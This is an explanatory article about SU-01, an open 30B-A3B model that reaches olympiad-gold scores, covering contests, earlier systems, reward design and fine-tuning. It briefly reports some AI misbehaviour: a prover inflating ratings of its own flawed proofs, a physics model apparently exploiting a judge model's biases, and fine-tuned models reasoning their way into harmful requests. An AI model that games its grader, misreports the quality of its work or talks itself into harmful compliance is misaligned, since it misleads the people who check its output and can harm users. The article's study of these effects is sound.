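# SU-01: Shanghai AI Lab's 30-billion-parameter olympiad model

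## Olympiads, medal lines and reasoning models

SU-01 is a language model for solving olympiad problems in mathematics and physics. Shanghai AI Laboratory released it in May 2026 with researchers from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Tsinghua University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Peking University. It is open-weight, so anyone can download and run it, and it is small by 2026 standards. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 35 out of 42 on both the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO).

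Both scores are good enough for a gold medal, but SU-01 needed test-time scaling to reach them, which meant working on each problem repeatedly, checking its own proofs and repairing them. With direct generation, meaning one response per problem and no later checking, it got 21 points on the IMO and 15 on the USAMO, enough for bronze. It did better in physics, passing the gold line on the theory papers of the International Physics Olympiad (IPhO) by direct generation in both years that the team tried, 2024 and 2025. Test-time scaling added a point or two.

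All of this happens in ordinary written language. The model card, *SU-01* (2026), describes a system that works without external tools, code execution or a symbolic solver.

### The three contests

The IMO is the world mathematics championship for secondary-school students, with teams of up to six from more than 100 countries. Contestants get six problems, three on each of two consecutive days, with four and a half hours a day and no calculators. Each problem is worth up to 7 points, with partial credit for progress and full marks only for a complete and correct argument. Each team's leader and coordinators appointed by the host must agree on every score, and disputes they cannot settle can ultimately go to the jury.

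The organisers choose the medal lines so that about half of the contestants win a medal, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3. The gold line, the lowest score that earned a human contestant gold, therefore depends on how hard the paper is. According to the IMO's *Results*, it was 24 in 2021, 29 in 2024 and 35 in 2025, the highest since 2005. In 2025, 72 of 630 contestants won gold, well above the one in twelve that the ratio implies, presumably because many of them tied on exactly 35, the score for five perfect solutions and nothing on the sixth problem. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025) lists three UK gold medallists with this pattern. SU-01 got its 35 the same way, so losing one point on any of the five problems would have meant silver.

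The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) uses the USAMO to help choose the American team for the IMO. Its format is almost the same as the IMO's, with six proof problems and nine hours spread over two days. The MAA gives gold to at least about 6% of competitors, silver to at least about 12% and bronze to at least about 18%. The 2026 exam, held on 21 and 22 March, was hard. Li and colleagues cite a median of 6 points among 340 competitors and a top score of 35, and the gold line was 25. SU-01 scored 35 on both contests, which was exactly the gold line at the IMO and ten points above it at the USAMO.

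| Exam | Full marks | Gold | Silver | Bronze | SU-01, direct generation | SU-01, test-time scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 42 | 35 | 28 | 19 | 21 | 35 |
| USAMO 2026 | 42 | 25 | 18 | 11 | 15 | 35 |
| IPhO 2024, theory | 30 | 20.8 | 11.1 | 3.6 | 23.5 | 25.3 |
| IPhO 2025, theory | 30 | 19.7 | 12.1 | 7.2 | 20.3 | 21.7 |

In the mathematics rows, human experts marked the 35-point results, while an automatic grader marked the direct ones, so the jump from 21 to 35 may not be due entirely to test-time scaling. The team limited SU-01 by the number of attempts and repair rounds, not by hours, so the comparison with human medallists covers the quality of the proofs but not speed.

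The 2025 IPhO had three theory problems and two experimental ones, each worth 10 points, according to *Physics Supernova* (2025), which introduces an AI agent for physics problems. The 37 contestants with the highest combined scores, out of 406, won gold. A language model cannot handle laboratory equipment, so the AI scores here cover only the 30 theory points. Each theory problem has three or four parts, each with several scoring points.

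The gold lines of 20.8 and 19.7 come from *HiPhO* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 13 recent physics olympiad papers. *HiPhO* also leaves out questions that ask for a drawing, which lowers the maximum for a model to 29.3 points in 2024 and 29.4 in 2025. Its gold line is the lowest theory score among the human gold medallists. The IPhO awards medals on the total score, so this line is not an official cut-off. It is also lenient, because a contestant with a brilliant experimental paper can win gold with a modest theory score.

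*Physics Supernova* puts the lowest theory score of a 2025 gold medallist at 19.4, slightly below the HiPhO figure. It also reports that ranking the contestants by theory alone gives a stricter line of 20.8, the score of the 37th contestant. SU-01 scores 20.3 with direct generation, which passes the lenient 2025 line but not the stricter one. With test-time scaling it scores 21.7, which passes both.

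### Right answers and complete proofs

Physics and mathematics olympiads also differ in what earns points. Yu and colleagues grade each physics problem twice, once on the final answer and once on the steps in the official marking scheme, and keep the higher score. A correct final answer gets full credit, and a solution with a wrong answer can still earn points for sound steps. Some mathematics exams, such as the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), grade only the final answer. American students take the AIME before the USAMO, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

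The IMO and the USAMO are proof exams. For full credit, "all the claims in your solution must be PROVED," according to the instructions for contestants in the MAA's *USAMO USAJMO 2024* (2024).

Problem 1 of IMO 2025, for example, concerns a triangle of grid points (a, b), where a and b are positive whole numbers and a + b is at most n + 1, for a whole number n of at least 3. Together, n different lines must cover all these points. A line is "sunny" if it is not parallel to the x-axis, the y-axis or the line x + y = 0. The goal is to find how many of the n lines can be sunny. The answer is 0, 1 or 3 for every n.

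A contestant could find this answer with some sketching. For n = 3 there are only six points, and trial and error turns up coverings with 0, 1 and 3 sunny lines but none with 2. Adding horizontal lines extends those coverings to every larger triangle. The answer "0, 1 or 3" is correct, but this work doesn't prove it, because it doesn't rule out a covering of some larger triangle with, for example, four or seven sunny lines.

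The natural repair is to work downwards. None of the lines along the triangle's three edges is sunny. If a covering contains one of these edge lines, removing it leaves lines that cover the next smaller triangle, with the same number of sunny lines as before, and one can repeat this until n = 3. Suppose the contestant writes this down but assumes, without proof, that the covering always contains an edge line. The answer and the method are still correct, but the argument skips the difficult part of the problem, which is proving that assumption, and so does not rule out four sunny lines for n = 4.

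Li and colleagues print the solution that SU-01 reached with test-time scaling, and it fills this hole. Each edge holds n points, and a line that does not run along the edge can meet it only once. Without an edge line, then, all n lines must cross all three edges, so none of them is parallel to an edge, so all of them are sunny. The proof then shows that n sunny lines are too few once n is 4 or more. For n = 4 the count is short: a sunny line passes through at most two of the points, four such lines reach at most eight, and the triangle has ten. (Odd values of n take more work, because there the count comes out exactly even.)

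The experts and the automatic grader scored SU-01 with only four marks, 0, 1, 6 and 7, so there was no mark between 1 for a promising start and 6 for a nearly finished proof. The bare answer to Problem 1 would get 1 point at best, and the version with the assumed edge line probably no more, since it lacks the main step. Both would get full credit on an exam graded only on the final answer.

The difference also shows across whole sets of problems. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model of about the same size as SU-01, scored 78.0% on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad-style problems graded only on the final answer. On IMO-ProofBench, which grades the whole proof, it scored 23.1%. The two sets contain different problems, so the grading does not explain all of the drop, but it probably explains much of it.

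### Tokens, experts and "30B-A3B"

A language model is a program that continues text. It processes text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a mathematical symbol. It computes a probability for each possible next token based on the tokens so far, picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The computation depends on numbers called parameters, which are adjusted during training. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long working before answering. On hard problems, SU-01's working can exceed 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel.

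An ordinary, "dense" language model uses every parameter to process every token. SU-01 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its parameters for each token. Some of its layers contain many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small component called a router. When a token reaches such a layer, the router scores each expert. The layer runs only the few experts with the highest scores and adds their outputs together, weighted by the scores. The word "expert" is slightly misleading, because nobody assigns the blocks a subject such as geometry, and any division of labour between them develops during training.

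The label "30B-A3B" means that a model has about 30 billion parameters in total, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token. All of them have to stay in memory because the next token may need any of the experts, and at the common precision of two bytes per parameter they take up about 60 gigabytes. Computation depends mostly on the active parameters. A usual rule of thumb is two arithmetic operations per active parameter, which gives about 6 billion operations per token, compared with 60 billion for a dense model with 30 billion parameters.

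SU-01 needs as much memory as a 30-billion-parameter model but uses closer to the compute of a 3-billion-parameter one. This estimate leaves out the work of attending to earlier tokens, which grows with the length of the text, so the saving on a very long proof is less than tenfold. It is still large, and it matters a lot for a system that writes several very long responses to a single problem.

### Training and test-time scaling

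Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example responses. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability it gives to each token in an example. For SU-01, a larger model generated the examples.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, and training makes those that score well more probable and those that score badly less probable. This requires only some way of telling good responses from bad ones, not an example solution for the model to copy.

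The reward is a score that can come from a simple check of the final answer or from a second model that reads the entire proof. Training pushes the model towards whatever scores highly, including any bad proofs that the grader wrongly accepts.

Test-time scaling (TTS) spends more computation on a problem after training, without changing the model's parameters. SU-01 writes a proof, looks for errors in it, rewrites it and checks again, until the proof passes several checks in a row or the budget runs out.

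## Gold-level systems before SU-01, 2024 to March 2026

By November 2025, an open model had reached olympiad gold, which had at first seemed to require a closed one. Gold still seemed to require a very large model until March 2026, two months before SU-01, when *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) described this earlier view and introduced a small open model that had reached gold. The belief about size still partly holds, because both that model and SU-01 learned from a much larger one.

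### Formal proofs in 2024

The best-known AI result at the 2024 IMO came from two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. Together they scored 28 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024).

AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step, so nobody has to judge whether a proof is correct. But people have written relatively little mathematics in such languages, which leaves little to train on. Google DeepMind therefore trained its Gemini language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into formal statements. AlphaProof searched for proofs or disproofs of these statements and trained the language model guiding its search on each one that passed the check. It kept training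 during the contest on its own variations of the contest problems.

AlphaGeometry 2 pairs a language model with a symbolic engine, a program that derives geometric facts by fixed rules. The language model can suggest adding a point or line to the diagram, and the engine works out what follows. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* reports a success rate of 84% on 25 years of IMO geometry problems, up from 54% for the previous version.

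At the 2024 contest, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Neither system solved either combinatorics problem. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers scored the four solutions by the IMO's rules and gave each full marks.

However, the comparison with human medallists was loose. People first had to translate the problems into formal language by hand, and although one solution took minutes, others took up to three days.

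### Ordinary language in July 2025

A year later, two companies reached 35 points on IMO 2025 with systems that read the official problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Google DeepMind's system, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, solved five of the six problems within the 4.5-hour limit. It explores several solutions at once and combines them before answering. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, write that the model was trained with new reinforcement learning techniques and had access to a collection of good solutions, and that its instructions included some general hints about IMO problems.

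OpenAI's result came from an experimental general-purpose model. The model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access, according to an announcement by OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog. Three former IMO medallists graded each proof independently and then had to agree on the score. Only 26 of the 630 human contestants did better, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*.

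Of these results, the IMO officially graded only Google DeepMind's from 2025. IMO coordinators marked the Gemini solutions by the same criteria as the students' papers. Gowers and Myers had applied the IMO's rules in 2024, but Luong and Lockhart say the first companies to get official grades, including Google DeepMind, got them in 2025. TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?* reported Luong's objection that OpenAI's graders had not worked from the IMO's official guidelines. This is a fair reason to treat OpenAI's exact score with some care, since one lost point would have meant silver, but a weaker reason to doubt that the model could solve the problems, because OpenAI posted the proofs online for anyone to check.

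Even the official grade covered only the written solutions. Luong and Lockhart add that the IMO did not validate the system, process or model. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, gave a similar warning about the computing behind the companies' results, according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *Humans outperform AI at top maths contest despite gold level scores*.

Both models were closed, so outsiders could not run them or study how they worked. The system Seed-Prover also solved five of the six problems, using formal proofs. Yichen Huang and Lin Yang reached gold level with commercial models, using a procedure of repeated checking and repair that SU-01 later adopted.

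### DeepSeekMath-V2 and the problem of judging a proof

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the first open model in this line, *DeepSeekMath-V2*, in November 2025 (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025). A computer can check a formal proof in Lean with certainty, but a proof in ordinary language needs a competent reader, and language models trained on final answers often accepted proofs with obvious flaws. So the team first trained a verifier to judge proofs, then trained a model to write proofs for it to check.

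The verifier takes a problem and a proof, lists any faults and gives a score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound one with small errors or omissions gets 0.5, and one with a fatal error or a serious gap gets 0. For training, the team collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a competition mathematics website. An existing DeepSeek model wrote proofs for them, revising each over several rounds, and mathematicians scored a random sample of the proofs.

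Reinforcement learning then trained the verifier to match the mathematicians' scores. If the expert's score is s and the verifier's is s′, the reward is

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

as long as the response follows a required format. A verifier that gives 1 to a proof the expert scored 0.5 therefore earns 0.5, and one that gives 1 to a worthless proof earns nothing.

This reward depends only on the score. Suppose an expert gave a proof 0 because it skips a case. A verifier that overlooks the missing case and marks a correct line as wrong would still get the full reward if it also gave the proof 0, though its critique would mislead anyone trying to repair the proof.

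Shao and colleagues closed this gap with a second check, which they call meta-verification. Mathematicians scored the verifier's written analyses, asking whether the faults were real and whether they justified the score. The team used these judgements to train a meta-verifier, and multiplied its score into the verifier's reward:

R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

Because the reward multiplies these terms, the verifier now gets little or nothing for a correct score that it justifies with an invented fault. On proofs held back from training, the average quality rating of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. These ratings may somewhat overstate the improvement, because they came from the same meta-verifier used to train the verifier.

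### How the prover learned from the verifier

In the simplest setup, the prover, which is the model that writes the proofs, receives the verifier's score as its reward. The team also wanted the prover to find its own mistakes, but when it wrote and assessed a proof in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even where the verifier easily found flaws.

They therefore had the prover follow each proof with an assessment in the verifier's format, and rewarded both parts:

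R = R_format × (0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z)

Here R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. R_Z is the reward for the self-assessment, which depends on how closely the prover's rating matches the verifier's and on whether the stated reasons are sound.

The prover always gets a higher reward for rating its own proof accurately, but it gains much more by fixing the proof's faults. A complete proof that the prover rates 1, with sound reasons for the rating, gets the full reward of 1. A proof with small gaps gets up to 0.62 if the rating is accurate and at most 0.50 if it is inflated. A worthless proof gets up to 0.24 if the prover rates it 0 and nothing if the prover rates it 1.

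As the prover improved, its mistakes became subtler and took people longer to find, so the team gradually automated the marking. The verifier wrote many separate analyses of each proof. Whenever one reported a fault, several rounds of meta-verification checked whether the fault was real, and a vote across the rounds decided. If the vote upheld enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof got that score. If it upheld none of the reported faults, the proof got 1. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training this process replaced human marking, and spot checks agreed well with expert judgement. The team used the new labels to improve the verifier, then used the verifier to train a better prover.

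The finished model does both jobs. Yang and colleagues list it as having 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. Storing all of them would take more than 1,300 gigabytes of memory, compared with 60 for SU-01 at the same precision.

It also used a lot of computation on hard problems. The search started with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, for a total of 4,096 analyses. The 64 best proofs then went back for rewriting, each paired with eight analyses, preferably ones that had found a fault. This could repeat for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 of its analyses.

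With this search, DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems on IMO 2025. On the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad (CMO) it solved four and got partial credit on another, enough for gold. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in North America where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians marked the proofs in all three contests.

On IMO-ProofBench, the set of 60 proof problems on which Qwen3.6-35B-A3B did poorly, DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 99.0% on the Basic half and 61.9% on the Advanced half. The gold-medal version of Gemini Deep Think scored 89.0% and 65.7%, so the open model was roughly level with the closed one on this benchmark. On the IMO 2025 exam, DeepSeekMath-V2 may have had an advantage over the July systems, because the problems and their solutions had been public for four months. They had been public for even longer when later models were tested.

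### DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes a general-purpose model and an experimental variant, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, built to test what longer reasoning could achieve. The main model's training penalises long responses. For Speciale, DeepSeek reduced that penalty, trained only on reasoning data and added the proof data and reward method from DeepSeekMath-V2. Yang and colleagues give Speciale's size as 671B-A37B too.

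Speciale scored 35 on IMO 2025, with five complete solutions and no points on Problem 6. It reached gold at the 2025 CMO, with 102 of 126 points. It also reached gold in two programming contests, the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) and the ICPC World Finals for university teams. For the mathematics contests, it used the same loop of writing, checking and rewriting as DeepSeekMath-V2.

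Speciale's longer responses take more compute. On IMO-AnswerBench, which grades only final answers, Speciale scored 84.5% with about 45,000 tokens per response, while Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 83.3% with about 18,000. But Speciale's long written arguments are useful for training smaller models, and it became the teacher model for Nemotron-Cascade 2 and later for SU-01.

### Nemotron-Cascade 2

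NVIDIA released Nemotron-Cascade 2 in March 2026. It is a 30B-A3B model, the same size as SU-01, and it scored 35 on IMO 2025.

Yang and colleagues started from a model that had been through general pretraining but no later training, and fine-tuned it on examples from many fields. The proof examples covered 98,000 problems. Speciale wrote all of them, about 410,000 proofs and 400,000 checks of proofs, so the small model could copy both activities. Seven further stages followed:

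1. Reinforcement learning on following instructions, such as keeping a response under 200 words.
2. Reinforcement learning on a mixture of multiple-choice science questions, tool use and structured output.
3. Distillation from earlier versions of the model.
4. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which another model, trained on people's preferences, compares responses.
5. Reinforcement learning on long documents.
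6. Reinforcement learning on competitive programming.
7. Reinforcement learning on software engineering.

The distillation stage is there because training on one skill can damage another. Some of the reinforcement learning, for instance, shortened the model's reasoning and could hurt its mathematics. To repair this, the model writes a response, and an earlier version that was better at that kind of task acts as its teacher. For each token in the response, training uses the difference

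a = log(teacher's probability) − log(model's probability)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the model gives it 0.3, then a is log 2, about 0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the probabilities are reversed, a is negative and training makes the token less likely. The model therefore gets a signal at every token, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives one score to the whole response.

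For mathematics, the teacher was the version of the model from right after fine-tuning. None of the seven stages rewards the model for a correct proof, so its skill at proofs probably came almost entirely from Speciale's examples, and the later training mostly had to preserve it.

At the IMO it also needed a large search. Following DeepSeekMath-V2's procedure, it wrote 128 proofs for a problem and checked each one 64 times, or 8,192 checks in the first round. It then rewrote the 32 best proofs using the criticism, for up to eight rounds. Each response takes much less compute with a small model, but the number of responses is still very large.

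The marking leaves some doubt about the score. Jiafan He, a co-author of the paper who won IMO gold in 2015, marked the solutions to Problems 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The team thought the long coordinate-geometry proof for Problem 2 would be hard for a person to check line by line, so they gave it to an automatic grader with a reference solution and a marking scheme. The grader gave it 7 points. The gold cutoff was exactly 35, so the medal depends on those points. Jiafan He also found superfluous steps in some proofs and occasional traces of unfinished reasoning.

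Nemotron-Cascade 2 also reached gold-level scores at the 2025 IOI and ICPC World Finals. On ProofBench, with repeated checking and repair, it scored 72.9% overall and 53.4% on the Advanced half, as judged by Speciale. Yang and colleagues noticed that Speciale's average marks were too generous. They gave DeepSeekMath-V2's Advanced proofs 73.8%, compared with 61.9% from human markers. Yang and colleagues therefore had Speciale mark each proof 64 times and counted the proof as 0 if any mark was 0. This lowered DeepSeekMath-V2's score to 57.7%, slightly below the score from human markers.

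The correction is sensible, but the team calibrated it on another model's proofs. Nemotron-Cascade 2 had learned to write proofs from Speciale, the same model that was now grading them, so both might overlook the same errors, and the correction would not account for that.

Other compact open models existed by then. QED-Nano has only 4 billion parameters, and Yang and colleagues quote a ProofBench score of 54.0% for it, graded by a different judge. P1-30B-A3B, the physics model from which SU-01 started, is the same size as SU-01 but scored only 20.0% on ProofBench by direct generation.

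### What was new about SU-01

| System | Date | Weights | Parameters | IMO score | Marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | July 2024 | Closed | – | 28 (2024) | Gowers and Myers |
| Gemini Deep Think | July 2025 | Closed | – | 35 (2025) | IMO coordinators |
| OpenAI's experimental model | July 2025 | Closed | – | 35 (2025) | Three former medallists |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | November 2025 | Open | 671B-A37B | 35 (2025) | Mathematicians |
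| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | December 2025 | Open | 671B-A37B | 35 (2025) | Not stated |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | March 2026 | Open | 30B-A3B | 35 (2025) | A co-author; automatic grader for Problem 2 |
| SU-01 | May 2026 | Open | 30B-A3B | 35 (2025) | Human experts |

Nemotron-Cascade 2, another small open model, reached gold level at the IMO two months before SU-01, with the same score on the same exam. Li and colleagues do not claim that SU-01 was first, but they describe Nemotron-Cascade 2 only as "approaching frontier mathematical and olympiad performance", which understates its result.

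The SU-01 team set out to show that a compact training recipe, applied in the same way to mathematics and science, could bring an existing small model to olympiad level. SU-01 went through one round of fine-tuning and two stages of reinforcement learning, on far fewer examples than Nemotron-Cascade 2. It started from P1, which had already had specialised physics training, so its full training history is longer than the recipe. Still, nobody had shown that a 30B-A3B model could reach IMO gold without NVIDIA's long sequence of stages.

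The other large difference is the reward for proofs. SU-01's second reinforcement learning stage scores whole proofs, with DeepSeekMath-V2 as the judge, whereas Nemotron-Cascade 2 learned to write proofs by imitation. When Li and colleagues compared the two models on ProofBench by direct generation, both scored 77.1% on the Basic half, but SU-01 led by 38.1% to 28.6% on the Advanced half. This fits the idea that rewarding proofs helps most on hard problems, though the models differ in too many other ways to be sure. With repeated checking and repair, the reported totals are 70.2% for SU-01 and 72.9% for Nemotron-Cascade 2. The teams used different search procedures and graded separately, so we can't tell from this small gap which model is better.

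SU-01 also scored 35 points on a newer exam, USAMO 2026. Yang and colleagues report no USAMO score. The 2026 exam did not exist when DeepSeek released the teacher model, Speciale, so the teacher could not have learned the exam's solutions in training. SU-01's score is therefore better evidence of problem-solving than another 35 on IMO 2025.

In physics, Nemotron-Cascade 2 passed the 2024 gold line by direct generation but missed the 2025 one, with 16.7 points against 19.7. SU-01 passed both, and so did two general models of similar size, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-31B, in Li and colleagues' tests. Gold-level physics was therefore not unusual for a small model by then, but SU-01 was the only small model in those tests with reported gold-level scores in both years of physics and at the IMO. The much larger Speciale also had gold-level scores in all three, with 25.1 and 21.9 points on the two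 physics papers.

DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter models wrote SU-01's example solutions and judged its proofs during training, just as Speciale had supplied the proofs for Nemotron-Cascade 2. A gold-level model could now run on far less hardware, but neither team had shown how to train one without help from a model more than twenty times its size.

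## The starting model and its fine-tuning on written proofs

SU-01 started from P1-30B-A3B, a physics model that was good at finding answers but poor at proving them. Its training began with supervised fine-tuning on 338,000 trajectories, or complete responses with their reasoning, from the teacher model DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Such training can damage a model's existing skills. To limit this, Li and colleagues sorted the examples so that each pass through them began with those least like P1's own writing. In a test on a different data mixture, this order did much better than a random one. The reason is unclear, and other recent studies of ordering have found smaller or opposite effects.

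### P1's answers and proofs

Shanghai AI Laboratory released P1 in November 2025 in two sizes. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025, *P1*) used only reinforcement learning to build the smaller one from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, an open reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

The training set had 5,065 physics problems, of which 4,126 came from olympiads held up to 2023 and the rest from competition textbooks. The team had collected 6,516 and removed some, including those that asked for a diagram, a proof or an explanation, which a program could not check. They also ran the Qwen model several times on each problem and dropped those it never solved or solved more than 70% of the time. This kind of training compares attempts at the same problem, so a problem is no use if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails.

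The reward depended only on final answers:

R = (number of correct answers) ÷ (number of answers the problem asks for)

A response with two correct answers out of three therefore earned 2/3, regardless of its working. A program compared the answers by fixed rules. When Chen and colleagues added a language model as a judge while training the larger P1, responses became far longer and exam scores fell. They suspect that P1 had learned to exploit the judge's biases, and that rewarding a few wrong answers did more harm than missing some correct ones.

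Responses grew longer during training, so the team raised the limits in three stages. The small P1 began with 16 attempts per problem and up to 48,000 tokens per response, and ended with 32 attempts and up to 64,000 tokens.

P1 scored 18.5 points on the 2025 IPhO theory paper and 22.3 on the 2024 paper, up from 15.6 and 19.7 for the Qwen model it came from. Li and colleagues measured slightly different scores for P1, 17.7 and 23.1, but in both sets of tests it passed the 2024 gold line and missed the 2025 one. P1 also beat the Qwen model on every mathematics, coding and general reasoning benchmark that Chen and colleagues tried, so the physics training seems to have helped in other subjects too.

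P1's physics training did not make it good at proofs. P1 did well on final-answer tests, scoring 69.3% on AnswerBench and about 90% on the 2025 and 2026 AIME, but it scored only 33.8% on the Basic half of ProofBench and 6.2% on the Advanced half. This is not very surprising, since the training left out proof questions and ignored the working. However, the training probably didn't cause the gap between final-answer and proof scores, because Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a general model, has the same gap.

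Li and colleagues chose P1 because it already had broad ability in mathematics and science. In their experience, fine-tuning a trained reasoner takes less work than teaching the same habits to a base model, which has only learned to predict general text. P1 could already follow instructions and solve problems, so the fine-tuning only had to change how it argued. Their reasoning is plausible, though they give no figures for the comparison. Starting from P1 also created a risk, since it had more problem-solving skill to lose than a base model.

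### Examples from the teacher model

The mathematics problems came from five kinds of source:

- olympiad materials published by the coach Evan Chen
- the Art of Problem Solving website
- the Shuzhimi Forum, a Chinese problem-solving community
- competition training books available online
- the harder part of DeepMath, a collection of problems with difficulty ratings

To keep the model from becoming too narrow, the team added science questions, coding problems and ordinary chat requests. They removed problems that also appear in the tests before generating responses with Speciale. This step is important because olympiad websites contain the kind of problem on which the team later tested SU-01. In describing the data, the team doesn't explain how they detected the overlaps.

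Speciale then wrote a response to each remaining problem. The team discarded noisy responses and any longer than 8,192 tokens, since very long examples can make training unstable. Speciale used about 45,000 tokens per response on AnswerBench, so the examples within this limit probably lean towards problems it found fairly easy. P1 can learn from them how to organise an argument, but they include no 100,000-token searches like those SU-01 later carried out.

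The limit may also have improved the quality of the proofs. In Li and colleagues' tests, Speciale scored only 34.3% on the Advanced half of ProofBench by direct generation, so its proofs of hard problems often have gaps. Its proofs of easier problems are presumably more reliable. The team does not describe a separate check that every proof in the training set was correct.

For the mathematics problems, Speciale also wrote examples in which it checked a solution it had already written, and others in which it rewrote the solution to fix the faults it had found. On a problem like the one about sunny lines, the check might show that the proof assumes an edge line without justification, and the rewrite would supply the missing argument. P1 had not been trained on either task, and SU-01 needs both for its test-time scaling.

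The final 338,000 trajectories include these checks and repairs. Training went through the set four times, adjusting the parameters after every 128 examples, for about 10,600 updates.

### How long examples can damage a model

Fine-tuning changes the same parameters that hold a model's existing skills, so it can damage those skills. *Through the Valley* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured this damage in nine models already trained to follow instructions, with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. The team fine-tuned them on between 8,000 and 220,000 long mathematical solutions by DeepSeek-R1, an earlier reasoning model.

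Training on 8,000 examples lowered accuracy across all the model families. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 dropped from 50% to 45%, and the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 kept only about a quarter of its original accuracy. More examples helped. The Qwen model was well above its starting point after 16,000, but Gemma 3 reached only 15% after all 220,000, compared with 24% before training.

Luo and colleagues think that the models learned to imitate careful reasoning before they could do it. After 8,000 examples, the Qwen models reconsidered their work in about 75% of responses, up from under 5%. Those responses were also much longer, which gave mistakes more chances to accumulate. The team tested this on arithmetic with 5 to 15 operations, to avoid the complications of real mathematics problems. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5's responses grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600, and its accuracy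 fell by 30%.

P1 was somewhat different because it already wrote long reasoning, so the fine-tuning had to replace one style with another. The general risk was the same, though, and Li and colleagues cite this study as a reason to use plenty of examples and several passes.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a stronger case for several passes in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, which shares an author, Yafu Li, with the SU-01 paper. They fine-tuned base models on about 20,000 long mathematical solutions and tracked the models' scores during training. Scores on several tests outside mathematics fell at first, then recovered and passed the starting level, so the training would have looked harmful if it had stopped after one pass.

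Ren and colleagues also compared two runs with the same number of updates, one using 2,500 examples eight times and the other using 20,000 examples once. On the 2024 AIME, the run with repetition scored 61.7% and the other 48.0%. Li and colleagues report that for examples of up to 8,192 tokens, four passes usually restored most of a model's ability if the data mixture and learning rate were suitable.

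They also tracked the truncation rate, the share of responses cut off at the maximum length. A model that has only partly learned the new style tends to repeat itself without making progress, so it often reaches the limit. The team took a rate below 5% on validation problems as a sign that the model had largely adapted.

Other groups have seen the same symptom. Ren and colleagues found that responses tended to be longest when performance was weakest and got shorter as it recovered. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that after ordinary fine-tuning on reasoning examples, a 3-billion-parameter model repeated itself and sometimes wrote without end. That team fixed the problem by also training the model to match a larger model's token probabilities.

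Fine-tuning can also cause damage that neither of these signs would reveal. Ren and colleagues found that their models complied with harmful requests more often after fine-tuning on long mathematical reasoning. In one model, the share of responses in which it reasoned its way into complying, for example by calling the request educational, rose from 6.3% to 67.3%. Li and colleagues tested SU-01 only on mathematics and science, so their results can't show whether it has the same problem.

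### Perplexity and the order of the examples

Perplexity measures how unexpected a piece of text is to a language model. To score an example, Li and colleagues gave P1 the problem and Speciale's response, and recorded the probability that P1 gave to each token of the response. If the response has T tokens with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_T, its perplexity is

PPL = exp( −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T) ÷ T )

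Suppose two responses have four tokens each. P1 gives the tokens of the first response probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8. The average of their logarithms is −0.164, so the perplexity is exp(0.164), or about 1.18. For the second response, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.05. The average logarithm is −1.727, so the perplexity is about 5.62. P1's average uncertainty per token in the second response is therefore about the same as in a choice among five or six equally likely tokens.

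Dividing by T stops long responses from scoring high just because they are long. Perplexity also differs from difficulty, since a hard problem can have low perplexity if Speciale's solution is close to what P1 would have written, and an easy one can have high perplexity if the style is unfamiliar to P1.

Li and colleagues sorted the examples from high perplexity to low instead of shuffling them, as is usual in fine-tuning, so the second response above would come before the first. They repeated this order in all four passes. The formula uses P1's probabilities from before fine-tuning, so "unfamiliar" means unfamiliar to the original P1, even in later passes, when the model had already seen every example. The model card, *SU-01*, links to the script for this stage.

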